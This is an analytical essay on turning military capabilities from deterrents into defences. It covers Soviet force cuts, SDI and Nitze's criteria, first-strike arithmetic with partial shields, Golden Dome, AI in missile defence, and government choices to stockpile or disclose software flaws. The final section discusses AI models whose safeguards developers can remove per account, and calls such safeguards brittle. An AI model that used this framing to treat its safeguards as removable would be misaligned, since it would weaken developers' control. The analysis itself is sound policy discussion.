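The Soviet Union came closer to testing the idea in 1987, when the Warsaw Pact declared its military doctrine strictly defensive. Western advocates of non-offensive defence also wrote to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, that year and received an encouraging reply. But the declaration gave existing forces a new aim without changing them. In the autumn of 1988, the Offense-Defense Working Group judged that the main tangible change so far was the start of the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan. It saw no decline in Soviet military spending and wanted negotiators to seek larger cuts from the Soviet side, which had more conventional forces.

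On 7 December, Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would make such cuts without waiting for a treaty. It would reduce its armed forces by 500,000 troops within two years. It would cut 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery systems and 800 combat aircraft in the European part of the country and on its allies' territory. It would withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary by 1991 and disband them. Altogether, Soviet forces in those countries would lose 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks.

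A full Soviet tank division had around 330 tanks, so the six divisions accounted for only about 2,000 of the 5,000 tanks. The rest had to come from units that stayed behind. Gorbachev said those units would be reorganised and become clearly defensive. He also promised to withdraw assault troops and the units that helped an army cross rivers under fire. An army would need these forces to advance across West Germany but would have little use for them when defending its own side of a river. The choice of units was therefore better evidence of Soviet intentions than the total number of troops.

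The reductions made a surprise attack much harder, because the Soviet Union would first have had to bring tanks and crossing equipment forward, and NATO would probably have noticed. But they did not remove the Soviet advantage in numbers. By NATO's count, the Warsaw Pact had about 51,500 tanks in Europe and NATO had about 16,400, so cutting 10,000 Warsaw Pact tanks would reduce the ratio from 3.1:1 to 2.5:1. By the Warsaw Pact's count, it had about 59,500 tanks and NATO had 30,700, so the same cut would reduce the ratio from 1.9:1 to 1.6:1.

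The change was only partly reversible. Disbanded divisions take a long time to rebuild, but the Soviet Union also moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Ural Mountains in 1989 and 1990, where it could store them outside the area covered by a later treaty. Before the speech, the Offense-Defense Working Group had estimated that military and security spending took about a quarter of Soviet national output. It suspected that Gorbachev wanted time to revive the economy and, with it, the country's long-term military potential. If so, the money saved on tanks could be spent on better weapons later.

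Soviet troops in Eastern Europe also served to keep communist governments in power, a purpose not reflected in Gorbachev's military figures. They had intervened in Hungary in 1956 and in Czechoslovakia in 1968. Hundreds of thousands remained after the reductions began, more than enough to intervene again, but they stayed in their barracks when the region's governments fell in 1989. Gorbachev had given up that purpose through a political decision that the number of tanks did not determine.

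That makes it hard to say how much the reductions persuaded the West. NATO governments welcomed them and could watch the trains carrying tanks leave. But within a year of the speech the Berlin Wall had opened, and Western governments had much stronger evidence of Soviet intentions than the way Soviet tank divisions were structured.

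## The 1980s plan to replace nuclear deterrence with missile defence

In a televised speech on 23 March 1983, published as *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative* (1983), US President Ronald Reagan proposed replacing nuclear deterrence with missile defence. He asked whether it would be better "to save lives than to avenge them" and called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The research programme that followed was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics nicknamed Star Wars.

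The speech was more cautious than its famous phrase suggests. Reagan expected the work to take decades and promised to keep the nuclear deterrent in the meantime. He said the research would respect the ABM Treaty's limits on missile defences. He also admitted that defences paired with offensive weapons could look like part of an aggressive policy. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Star Wars Speech* (2004) estimates that 80% of the speech dealt with the need to rearm against the Soviet Union rather than with missile defence.

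Reagan wanted to shift US policy, and eventually the budget, from threatening retaliation to intercepting an attack. Nobody proposed turning the retaliatory missiles themselves into interceptors, since a missile in a North Dakota silo cannot stop a warhead falling on Chicago. The interceptors and sensors would all be new. The United States would have to pay for both kinds of force for many years, because it could not safely give up the old one until the new one worked.

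Two years later, the budget had hardly begun to change. In February 1985, the budget director David Stockman showed Kenneth Dam, the deputy secretary of state, where the growth in defence spending was going. Dam wrote in a personal note, printed in the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the period, that none of it was due to SDI or the new MX missile. Strategic programmes would stay level for four years, and the growth would go to conventional forces, mainly to make them readier and able to fight for longer.

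### Nitze's three phases

Paul Nitze, an arms negotiator in his late seventies who had worked on nuclear policy since the Truman administration, tried to turn Reagan's hope into a plan. Cornell University Press' *The Strategic Concept*, a chapter from a biography of Nitze, describes how he drafted it in December 1984 with the State Department physicist James Timbie. Secretary of State George Shultz presented it to the Soviet foreign minister in Geneva the next month. Nitze explained it in public on 20 February 1985, in a speech in Philadelphia. His "strategic concept" had three phases:

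- In the near term, about ten years, both sides would still deter each other by threatening retaliation. They would make radical cuts in their offensive nuclear weapons while the United States continued SDI research within the ABM Treaty.
- During a transition that might last decades, they would gradually add non-nuclear defences, and deterrence would come from a mixture of defences and nuclear weapons. Nitze wanted the two countries to manage this together.
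- In the ultimate phase, they would reduce nuclear weapons to zero if technical and political conditions allowed. Defences would remain in case somebody cheated.

Nitze also set three criteria for deploying any defence, which Arms Control Wonk's *Nitze's Strategic Concept* (2010) summarises. It had to be feasible. It also had to be survivable because, as Time reported, he thought vulnerable defences would be tempting targets. Finally, it had to be cost-effective at the margin, meaning that adding enough defence to stop one more warhead had to cost less than adding the warhead.

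Suppose, using invented figures, that the Soviet Union can add a warhead for $20 million, and that an American interceptor costs $4 million and hits half the time. Four interceptors would destroy the warhead about 94% of the time for $16 million, which is less than the warhead costs, so the defence passes. But the Soviet Union could also spend $1 million on nine light decoys that look like the warhead to American sensors. The United States would then have to fire four interceptors at each of ten objects. That would cost $160 million, compared with $21 million for the warhead and decoys, so the defence would fail.

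Some supporters of SDI thought that Nitze wanted it to fail. Daniel Graham, a retired general who led a group campaigning for missile defence, said Nitze's criteria were meant "to kill" the programme's prospects. General William Burns, who had served on one of Nitze's negotiating teams, replied that they would kill only a premature deployment of something nobody knew would work. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, described using SDI to obtain deep cuts in nuclear weapons as a great "sting operation".

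The criteria helped the administration's deal-makers by putting arms reductions ahead of SDI, but they were not only a tactic. *The Master of the Game* (Burr and Wampler, 2004) describes cost-effectiveness at the margin as a question Nitze often asked about anti-missile systems. A supporter of SDI could reasonably ask it too, because a defence that fails this test encourages the opponent to build more missiles.

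A week after the Philadelphia speech, Dam wrote that reconciling SDI with deep reductions was "a difficult point in our own thinking". Reagan was firmly committed to both, and Dam thought departments could not address such basic questions through the process they used to agree policy. He was glad that Nitze was working on the problem. Soviet officials were arguing that they would have to enlarge their missile force if SDI went ahead.

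The Soviet argument had strategic logic as well as propaganda value. A shield that could stop 150 warheads would weaken an arsenal of 500 much more than one of 5,000. A government that expected its rival to build the shield would therefore be reluctant to cut its arsenal, even if it would otherwise have welcomed cuts.

### Limiting damage with counterforce

Some strategists thought counterforce strikes on Soviet missiles could already protect American cities. If they were right, a deterrent force could also serve as a defence without new equipment.

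In *Nuclear Strategy and National Style* (1981), a study for the US Defense Nuclear Agency, the strategist Colin Gray compared five policies, which ranged from accepting that the United States and the Soviet Union were both vulnerable to relying mainly on defences. He recommended "damage limitation for deterrence and coercion", a policy that balanced offensive and defensive forces and used both to limit damage. He argued that American planners should pay as much attention to protecting their own country as to destroying Soviet assets.

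Suppose, for example, that an opponent has 1,000 warheads and a counterforce strike destroys 80% of them. The remaining 200 are enough to hit each of fifty cities four times. If a missile defence then intercepts 150 of these, only 50 land. A counterforce strike and a missile defence therefore work much better together than separately, so a rival would find the combination alarming.

Counterforce works best for the side that strikes first, because a country that waits until an attack has begun will hit some empty silos. A country that relies on counterforce for protection therefore has a reason to attack early in a crisis, and its opponent has a reason to launch before losing its missiles. Interceptors do not need to be used early, because they target missiles that have already been launched.

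By the mid-1980s, Gray believed that counterforce was becoming less reliable. American missiles might leave their silos before Soviet warheads arrived, and the new Ohio-class submarines were extremely hard to find. He thought Soviet planners should therefore conclude that intercepting missiles would limit damage better than attacking them before launch. The same reasoning applied to American planners whenever the Soviet Union moved missiles onto trucks, trains or submarines.

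### The argument over a transition

Gray and his colleague Keith Payne were among the main advocates of moving from nuclear offence to defence. Gray's testimony to Congress appears in a posthumous collection, *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control* (2026). Four former officials, McGeorge Bundy, George Kennan, Robert McNamara and Gerard Smith, opposed the move in *The President's Choice* (Foreign Affairs, winter 1984/85). The political scientist Charles Glaser made a different case in *Why Even Good Defenses May Be Bad* (1984).

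Advocates of missile defence started from the view that deterrence by retaliation would not work forever. Gray accepted that it was probably robust and that nobody could calculate the chance of failure. But even a very small annual risk adds up over time. If the chance of failure were 0.5% a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance of at least one failure would be 22% over fifty years and 39% over a century. And if deterrence failed, American society would have no protection.

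This is a good reason to look for an alternative, but the alternative must also be less likely to fail. Glaser doubted that it would be, even if both countries had nearly perfect defences. A small technical advance changes little when each side has thousands of warheads that can reach the other, but if neither side can land any, a discovery that lets one side land 50 would let it destroy dozens of cities while remaining safe itself. Each country would race to make such a discovery and to prevent the other from making one.

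Gray gave the opposite argument about a world with few nuclear weapons. In the 1980s it made no difference if the Soviet Union hid twenty or thirty extra warheads, but if everybody else had disarmed, the same warheads might let it intimidate the world. Defences would force a cheat to hide many more weapons, which inspectors would be more likely to notice. Both Gray and Glaser worried about a small advantage in a world without large arsenals, but Gray expected defences to cancel it, while Glaser worried that it might be a way through the defences.

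They also disagreed about whether defence could overtake offence. Gray thought that Soviet planners would stop adding missiles once getting each extra warhead through the defences became too expensive. He argued that the United States could afford missile defence, assuming a cost of $500 billion over twenty years, or about 8% of a defence budget of $300 billion a year.

*Managing the Transition from Nuclear Offense to Strategic Defense* (1985), by Loren Thompson of Georgetown University, tried to show that deploying defences need not cause an arms race. The United States would build defences only if the Soviet Union could not defeat them by adding missiles, in which case the Soviet Union would have no reason to add any. The argument works only if both governments know in advance how well the defences will perform and agree about it. A cautious Soviet planner would probably have added missiles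 in case the defences worked, and a cautious American planner would have prepared for those missiles.

The four former officials thought that only a perfect shield would be enough, because any nuclear explosion would be too many, and that a perfect shield was impossible. They also expected the programme to break the ABM Treaty and the Soviet Union to respond with more weapons. They recommended limiting SDI to research and making a serious effort to talk to Moscow. Gray replied that new technology had made many weapons obsolete in the past. That history shows that a shield was conceivable, but not that anyone knew how to build one.

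Thompson's own list of requirements makes the plan look harder. The United States would need air defences too, because the Soviet Union could get round a missile shield with more bombers and low-flying cruise missiles. It would also need civilian shelters, because some weapons would get through. Thompson found little sign that the US government was planning for either.

The plan to make nuclear weapons obsolete also involved improving them, because the Soviet Union would probably build defences of its own and American missiles would have to get past these until the transition was complete. Thompson worried that Congress was developing a small missile, Midgetman, with a single warhead and little or no room for decoys. He also relied on nuclear weapons to discourage Moscow from attacking the American defences during construction.

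The last disagreement was over what would happen if defences were only partly effective. According to Payne's history for the National Institute for Public Policy (2021), American officials during the Cold War described their own country's vulnerability as stabilising. On this view, the Soviet Union would stay calmer if it was confident that it could retaliate, and missile defence was dangerous because it might take that confidence away. Gray thought the reverse was true, because any defence, even a simple one, would make an attacker less sure of success and so discourage the attack.

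### When a partial shield rewards striking first

An example shows where each side was right. Two rivals have 1,000 warheads each, of which the other can hit 800 and can't reach 200. Each can intercept 150 incoming warheads. If one side fires everything first, 850 warheads arrive and destroy the 800 exposed ones. The victim fires its remaining 200, the attacker intercepts 150 of them, and 50 land. If the attacker had waited and been struck first, 850 would have landed on it.

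Without defences, 200 would have landed on the side that struck first. The defences therefore stop only 15% of a full attack but 75% of the retaliation by a damaged force. This is how SDI could be both of little use against a planned attack and a threat to stability, a pair of claims that Gray had accused his critics of holding inconsistently.

A government that cares only about how many warheads land on its territory should strike first if it expects fewer to land that way than if it waits. The number it expects if it waits is its estimate of the chance of being attacked, multiplied by the number that would land if it were struck first.

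| Warheads out of reach on each side | Warheads each side can intercept | Land on a side that strikes first | Land on a side that is struck first | Chance of attack above which striking first pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | None | 200 | 1,000 | 20% |
| 200 | 150 | 50 | 850 | 6% |
| 500 | None | 500 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 500 | 150 | 350 | 850 | 41% |

With 200 warheads out of reach, the defences make a first strike worthwhile at a much lower level of suspicion. In a crisis, each government also knows the other is making the same calculation, which makes an attack more likely.

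Submarines weaken this result considerably. In the bottom two rows, each side has 500 warheads out of reach, perhaps because it has put more of them to sea. Even with defences, 350 warheads then land on the side that strikes first. The same number land if the victim keeps its missiles on alert and launches 300 of the 800 exposed warheads before the attack arrives. But a government that launches on warning could start a war over a false alarm.

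Gray granted that a first strike would do better than a second against defences, but asked why a government would expect to do well enough. Fifty warheads would be the worst disaster in most countries' history, and no sane leader would accept them to avoid a 7% risk. This is his best point, because the formula treats 850 warheads as 17 times as bad as 50, while to many leaders both would mean the end of their country. Warheads aimed at missile bases would also kill fewer people than the same number aimed at cities, so waiting is less harmful than the table implies.

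His reply is weaker when war seems almost certain, because a leader may then be looking for the least terrible option. It also gets weaker as defences improve. If each side could intercept 200 warheads, a side that struck first would suffer no nuclear retaliation, while one that waited would be hit by 800. The advantage of going first disappears only when each side can intercept all 1,000. To reach a nearly perfect shield, both countries would therefore have to go through a long period in which their defences could stop retaliation but not a full attack.

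Whether missile defences discourage a first strike depends on what they protect. Thompson wanted the United States to defend its missile silos first, which is easier than defending cities because a silo can survive a fairly close explosion. Interceptors that can protect only silos make striking first less attractive, because they strengthen the victim's retaliation without protecting the attacker's cities. But Thompson expected his silo defences to give cities some protection too, and a Soviet planner would have had to guess how much.

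The example also explains Dam's difficulty with deep reductions. Suppose both sides halve their arsenals to 500 warheads, keep 100 of them out of reach, and can still intercept 150. A first strike now delivers 350 warheads and can destroy 350 of the victim's. The attacker can intercept all of the remaining 150, so the reductions have removed the victim's ability to retaliate. To avoid this, the two countries would have to limit their defences as well or put more of their remaining weapons at sea.

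Gray wanted to ensure that Soviet planners never had a plausible theory of victory during the transition. He warned against relying too early on a deterrent that might exist later instead of one that already existed. But he also thought it was probably essential for Soviet leaders to expect the military balance to move against them, since their anxiety would make them negotiate. These aims are hard to combine, because a government that expects to be weaker in five years has a reason to act now. Gray did not want the Soviet Union to deploy a national defence first, in case it used the advantage to intimidate others, and Soviet leaders had the same reason to fear American defences.

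### What became of the plan

Reagan and Gorbachev came close to agreeing on very deep cuts in nuclear weapons in Reykjavik in October 1986. The talks failed because Gorbachev wanted to confine SDI to the laboratory and Reagan, who had offered to share the technology, would not agree. They signed a treaty on intermediate-range missiles the following year without settling their disagreement over SDI. In 1991, the two countries agreed to reduce their long-range weapons too. Something like Nitze's near-term phase took place, but the transition to defence did not follow.

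The programme's aims also shrank. As early as 1984, a presidential directive described its goal as enhancing deterrence, according to Thompson. *Discriminate Deterrence*, published by the Commission on Integrated Long-Term Strategy in January 1988, recommended a mix of offensive and defensive systems. The commission wanted strategic defence to help deter nuclear attack and make it safer to reduce offensive weapons, but it also wanted the United States to keep enough nuclear forces to answer a massive attack. Its members included Henry Kissinger and Zbigniew Brzezinski, so this was a mainstream view by then.

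In 1991 President George H. W. Bush reduced the plan to defence against limited strikes, and the Clinton administration closed the SDI office in 1993. The Center for History and New Media puts the spending at more than $60 billion by the end of the century, with no working system produced. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and began installing interceptors in Alaska two years later. There are now 44 in Alaska and California, intended to stop a small attack by a country such as North Korea. They have hit their targets in just over half of their tests.

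The plan failed the first test of conversion, which is whether the capability produces the new effect. It had other effects, including on Soviet negotiators, but the United States still relies on retaliation to deter Russia and China. It is harder to say whether a transition to defence would have been as dangerous as critics feared, because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union built enough defences to find out.

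### Golden Dome

On 27 January 2025, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to plan a new missile shield, now called Golden Dome. In the order, he praised Reagan's attempt and called for far more than the existing defence against small attacks. The new shield was to protect against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles from any opponent, including Russia and China, with interceptors in space to hit missiles soon after launch. In May, Trump said the system would cost $175 billion, be ready before the end of his term and stop close to 100% of missiles.

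Golden Dome would add missile defence to nuclear deterrence rather than replace it. The same order says the United States will guarantee its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, and the country is still replacing its missiles, bombers and submarines with new ones. This avoids giving up a working deterrent for an unproven defence. But Golden Dome still has the problem of a partial shield, and it has no equivalent of Nitze's near-term phase, in which the two sides would first cut their arsenals. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, New START, expired in February 2026.

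Nitze's criteria are still useful for judging the project. The space-based interceptors are the hardest part to justify. An interceptor has to be nearby to reach a missile during the few minutes its engines burn, but satellites in low orbit spend most of their time far from the launch site. In early 2025, a study group of the American Physical Society estimated that countering ten solid-fuelled missiles launched in quick succession would take about 16,000 interceptors in orbit.

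That is 1,600 interceptors for each missile. If an opponent could add a missile to the salvo for $100 million, each interceptor would have to cost less than $62,500, including its launch, to pass the cost test. No space company sells anything at close to this price. The Congressional Budget Office reached a similar conclusion in May 2025, estimating that space-based interceptors able to stop just one or two missiles from a country like North Korea would cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over twenty years.

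The satellites might not survive an attack either. They follow predictable orbits, and an opponent would need to destroy only those about to pass over its launch sites. It could do this just before attacking, which is the danger Nitze had in mind. Replacing lost satellites quickly would help, but not within the few minutes that matter.

Ground-based interceptors are easier to protect and could be useful against a handful of missiles. A limited Golden Dome might therefore work well against a North Korean attack or an accidental launch. The critics' objections apply mainly to the larger promise of protecting the United States from Russia and China.

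In a joint statement in May 2025, Russia and China called Golden Dome deeply destabilising and said it ignored the connection between offensive and defensive weapons. They have an interest in discouraging American defences, but their complaint follows the logic of the example above. It applies more strongly to China, whose stockpile held roughly 600 nuclear warheads in 2025, compared with more than 4,000 in Russia's. A shield that could stop a hundred warheads would hardly affect Russia, but Chinese planners would have to ask how many of their missiles would survive a first strike.

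Russia has also looked for ways around a shield, as Thompson expected. In 2018, President Putin presented a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-armed underwater drone as answers to American missile defence, and Russia announced tests of both in October 2025. Neither weapon would follow the path through space that missile interceptors are built to block. China was already enlarging its arsenal before Trump's order, so Golden Dome cannot have started that buildup, but it gives Beijing a reason to continue.

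### How AI could affect interception and retaliation

AI could change this balance by improving defences or making an opponent's retaliatory weapons easier to find. Generous and colleagues expect a government that uses AI well to have much better weapons and defences and to make decisions in real time. They don't estimate how much better an AI-assisted shield would be.

AI might help most by recognising decoys. In the earlier example, the defence had to fire at ten objects, one warhead and nine decoys. If AI could rule out eight of the decoys, the defence would have to fire at only two objects. The cost of stopping the warhead would fall from $160 million to $32 million, compared with the $21 million the attacker spent. The defence would still fail Nitze's test, though by much less. But if the AI mistook the warhead for a decoy 10% of the time, the chance of destroying it would fall from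 94% to 84%.

Such a system would be hard to train because nobody has millions of recordings of Chinese decoys in space, and China would not reveal its best ones in advance. The attacker could also use AI to design decoys that deceive the defender's sensors. A defence that performed well against American test targets might therefore do badly in the only real attack it faced.

Faster decisions would reduce the number of space-based interceptors a country needs. Suppose an interceptor has 120 seconds to reach a missile after the commander spends 30 seconds deciding to fire. If software makes the decision almost at once, the interceptor has 150 seconds and can cover an area about 56% larger. The country would then need roughly a third fewer interceptors, but still more than a thousand for each missile in the American Physical Society's case, assuming that its estimate had not already allowed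 for instant decisions. Deciding this quickly would also mean letting software fire before a person had checked the warning.

An AI that could find submarines might matter more, because the earlier table shows how much safer both sides are when many of their weapons are out of reach. Generous and colleagues list identifying undersea vehicles among the problems where AI systems could try a huge number of ideas with little effort, because it is easy to check whether an idea works. That seems too optimistic. A new method for cracking codes can be tested on a computer in minutes, but a method for finding quiet submarines has to work in real oceans against crews who are trying to hide.

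An attacker would also have to find every submarine. Suppose ten are at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of finding and sinking each one. If the chances are independent, it would sink all ten only 60% of the time, and a single surviving submarine might carry 80 warheads. But the chances may not be independent, because a breakthrough that exposed one submarine might expose every submarine of the same type.

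Better tracking and better defences would reinforce each other here. The surviving submarine's 80 warheads would be enough to deter an attacker without missile defences, but one that could intercept 150 warheads might hope to stop them all. Neither technology has to be perfect if a government believes that its defences will intercept the warheads from any submarine its tracking misses. AI that improved both could therefore undermine deterrence more than an assessment of either one would suggest.

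Most analysts who have published on the question still doubt that AI will make a disarming strike possible. In Foreign Affairs in August 2025, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani doubted that AI would soon end mutual nuclear deterrence, even though it might help states track submarines and mobile launchers, interfere with command systems and intercept missiles. James Fearon pointed out that nobody could rehearse such a strike. These are good reasons for a leader not to attack, but they are less reassuring to the other side, which cannot see what its rival's AI has discovered and may prepare for the worst.

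The defender can respond by keeping more submarines at sea, using decoys and making its weapons harder to detect, and AI could help with all of this. The difficulty is making such changes quickly. Generous and colleagues point out that even modest changes to American warheads usually take a decade, and they are unsure whether any changes to the present force would protect it from weaknesses that AI might find. They suggest preparing a wider variety of ways to retaliate, including some that the United States has developed but never deployed, so that a rival could not disarm the country with one discovery. They acknowledge that this might start a destabilising arms race.

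Keeping more missiles ready to launch on warning would restore some of the threat of retaliation within days, faster than building new weapons, but leaders would have only minutes to decide whether a warning was genuine. A government that merely suspected that AI had exposed its submarines might accept that risk even if they were still safe.

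## Turning AI deterrents into defences, and defences into deterrents

Reagan's plan depended on interceptors that nobody had built. AI capabilities can often change purpose with far less new equipment, because the same search for software flaws can help an attacker break in or an engineer fix the flaws. The value of such a change still depends on the five tests of conversion: its effect, its speed, whether it can be reversed, whether the old purpose survives, and what the opponent believes.

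### A secret stock of software flaws

Intelligence agencies keep some of the zero-day vulnerabilities they find and write programs, called exploits, that use these flaws to get into systems. Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied a collection of zero-days for RAND in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* and found that writing an exploit took a median of 22 days.

A stock of exploits is hard to use as a deterrent. If a government tells its rival which flaw it would use, the rival can repair that flaw, so the government can only threaten in general terms and hope its reputation makes the threat credible. Much of the stock's value also comes from spying, which works best when the target suspects nothing.

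An agency can turn a flaw into a defence by reporting it to the software's maker. The maker's repair then protects everyone who installs it, including the rival, and the agency cannot reverse this. Schneier on Security writes that the flaws Mozilla found with Mythos and fixed in Firefox "will never again be available to attackers", and those attackers include American spies.

Turning a deterrent into a defence by disclosing a software flaw is slow. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI's effect on vulnerability research, examined 1,417 advisories from a programme that gives software makers 120 days to fix a flaw. The median time from report to repair was between 96 and 119 days every year from 2016 to 2026. Users then have to install the repair, and in large organisations it can take more than six months to reach 90% of machines. If a government discloses a flaw in January,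 one in ten computers in such an organisation may still have it in October.

The flaw therefore loses its old purpose gradually. The agency can still use it against targets that have not updated, but so can anyone who works out the flaw by studying the repair.

### Whether to keep a flaw or disclose it

A simple rule compares the two choices over one year. The government should keep the flaw secret if

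v > r × d

where v is what the flaw is worth to it that year, r is the chance that a rival finds the same flaw, and d is the damage to its own side if that happens. With v = 1 and d = 10, the choices are equally good when r is 10%.

| Yearly chance that a rival finds the flaw (r) | Expected damage (r × d) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 0.57 | Keep it secret |
| 10% | 1 | Equal |
| 15% | 1.5 | Disclose it |
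| 50% | 5 | Disclose it |

The 5.7% comes from Ablon and Bogart, who obtained data from 2002 to 2016 on more than 200 exploits from a private source they call BUSBY. They found that after a year, outsiders had typically discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of a given stock. The figure was below 1% over 90 days and 40% over the full 14 years. An exploit lasted 6.9 years on average.

This figure is historical and measures something slightly different from r. Ablon and Bogart could count a rediscovery only when someone made the flaw public. Public disclosure loses the agency its exploit, but it also lets the software's maker start on a repair. A rival agency that found the flaw and kept it secret would do more harm, and its discovery would not appear in the data.

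Other researchers found a higher rate of rediscovery in the same year. Schneier on Security's *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017) summarises a study, published by Harvard's Belfer Center, in which two or more parties independently discovered 15 to 20% of flaws within a year. For Android phones, the figure was 13.9% within 60 days. One likely reason for the gap is that BUSBY's researchers looked for different flaws, with different methods, from people who report what they find. With the values in the table, the RAND estimate favours secrecy and the higher estimate favours disclosure, so it was uncertain which was better even before people used AI models to find flaws.

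A rival can also steal a flaw. *Auditing the Government's Vulnerability Stockpile* (2024), a law review article, discusses the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks of 2017, which both used an exploit stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). If an agency has a 5% chance each year of having a flaw stolen, the combined risk of theft and rediscovery rises from 5.7% to 10.4%, which is enough to favour disclosure.

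Ablon and Bogart point out that a low rediscovery rate could mean that flaws are very hard to find, so a rival probably won't find this one. It could also mean that flaws are so plentiful that two searchers rarely find the same one. Repairing a flaw would then protect users only a little, because an attacker can use another. Both explanations give some support to secrecy. But if flaws are plentiful, v is small too, since the agency could replace whatever it gave up.

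The rule also assumes that a disclosure prevents all the damage at once. If repairs are slow and it prevents only half the damage in the first year, the break-even rate doubles to 20%. A country that updates its computers slowly therefore gains less from disclosing flaws, at least at first, and faster updates would give it less reason to keep flaws secret.

### How AI has changed rediscovery

Nobody appears to have repeated RAND's measurement on a stockpile from the past two years, but the limited evidence available suggests that rediscovery has become more common.

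In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, an April 2026 message to a security mailing list, Lang (2026) reported that his team at the software company Red Hat was seeing independent groups using language models report the same flaws during the embargo, the period in which finders keep a flaw secret so that the maker can fix it. Another member of the list had argued that developers should treat any flaw found with a language model as already public. According to Lbath and colleagues, the Linux kernel's maintainers now ask for this. In October, three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a language that runs many websites, within six weeks of each other, and attackers tried to exploit it before the embargo ended.

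Rediscovery does not require the best models. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested ten small or cheap models on real flaws that AI systems had found earlier. Scanning the same code repeatedly found more of them, as expected, since a scan with a 5% chance of spotting a flaw has a 64% chance of spotting it at least once in 20 independent tries. Dividing the scans among different models found even more, because the models missed different flaws. But the test supplied the files that contained the flaws, which removes much of the work of a real search.

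The programming language mattered a great deal. All the models found the same 21 flaws, 18 of which were in JavaScript or PHP. They all missed another 11, nine of which were in C, the language most operating systems are written in. A secret flaw in a web application is probably much less likely to stay secret than one deep in an operating system.

Public records of flaws have also grown faster, with Lbath and colleagues counting 89,749 newly published flaws from January to October 2026, compared with 39,638 a year earlier. Where they could date the code, people were reporting severe flaws at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often as before. If flaws really last seven years on average in a stockpile, it contains mostly old ones.

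If the risk to a stockpile grew as fast as the number of all published flaws, RAND's 5.7% would rise to about 12%. If the risk grew at the lowest rate estimated for old, severe flaws, the figure would rise to about 30%. Either figure would favour disclosure in the example. These extrapolations are guesses, because few records name the tool that found a flaw and many of the new flaws would never have interested spies.

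However, among the flaws that the US government lists as under attack, the share listed by the day the flaw was published has stayed between 24 and 30% every year since 2022. If rivals were secretly finding far more of the same flaws, we might expect this share to have risen, because attackers would be using more of them before publication. The table's 50% figure is therefore a possibility to prepare for, but nobody has shown that it is true today.

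An agency could estimate r by repeatedly running models that anyone can download on the same software, without indicating where the flaw is. If the models find the flaw often, keeping it secret achieves very little. A rival's private model might still find it even if these models don't.

### How the US government decides

The U.S. government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) makes disclosing software flaws the default unless there is a "demonstrable overriding interest" in using them. An agency that finds a flaw submits it to a secretariat with a recommendation. Other agencies with a stake have five business days to agree or object, according to the law firm Wiley's *White House Releases New Charter for Disclosing Private Sector Cybersecurity Flaws*. A review board drawn from several departments then approves their agreement or, if they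 disagree, votes. The board, which does not include the company that made the software, weighs defence, intelligence and law enforcement, commercial effects, and relations with other countries.

The NSA runs the secretariat, as Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes* notes, and it is also one of the main users of secret flaws. The policy analyst Andi Wilson welcomed the published rules in FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017), but worried that they rested on executive action, which a later president could change, rather than on an act of Congress.

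Contracts can also restrict what the government discloses about flaws it buys. In RAND's data, flaws bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average. The flaws that others are most likely to find may therefore be the hardest for the government to disclose.

The board has options between secrecy and full disclosure. For example, it can give government agencies a workaround without telling the software's maker about the flaw. This protects some of the government's own computers and keeps the exploit usable, but it leaves hospitals and businesses exposed, and a rival that learns of the workaround may guess what the flaw is.

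The procedure suits flaws that arrive one at a time. If AI gave an agency 1,000 new flaws a month and the board spent ten minutes on each, the reviews would take 167 hours, more than a full-time job for every member. The board would have to decide by category instead, perhaps by disclosing every flaw that freely available models can find. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier on Security, 2026) argues more broadly that governments, software makers and infrastructure operators should coordinate disclosure nationally and internationally, since AI is now finding flaws in both the United States and China.

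### A model whose safeguards decide its purpose

In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. As with OpenAI's restricted version of GPT-6 Astra, the developer can change what a customer is able to do without training another model.

That makes the conversion quick and cheap. A filter that scores requests is separate from the model, so an engineer can turn it off for one account in minutes. Removing refusals trained into the model takes longer, but still far less time than the original training.

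The developer can also restore the safeguards, but it cannot take back what a user has already learned, such as the flaws the model found during a week of full access.

An AI capability can gain a new purpose and still fully serve its old one. Each tube on a submarine holds one kind of missile at a time, but copies of the same model can help a hospital's security team and a military hacking unit simultaneously.

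Outsiders can test the public version of a model and confirm that it refuses to write an exploit, but the test does not show who has a less restricted version or what they use it for. A rival therefore has reason to suspect that it is used for attacks. *America's Next Top (Cyber) Model* (Uren, 2026) argues that the NSA and the military's Cyber Command need access to the models of every American AI company, because nobody knows which company will have the best model next. In June, the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) described the US government as restricting access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5. A Chinese official may see a model that only approved Americans can use as a weapon, even if every approved user is using it to repair software.

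The conversion depends on telling attackers from defenders, and their requests are often identical. Lbath and colleagues divide vulnerability research into finding a flaw, proving it is real, writing a repair and checking the repair. They class only writing the repair as mainly defensive. The proof is often a working exploit, and two programmes that pay for reports of flaws now require a proof with each one. A filter that blocks exploits would therefore also hinder people trying to get software fixed.

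Developers respond by checking users' identities. Lbath and colleagues found no measurement of whether these checks reduce misuse. Before the 2026 models appeared, Generous and colleagues called model safeguards "notoriously brittle".

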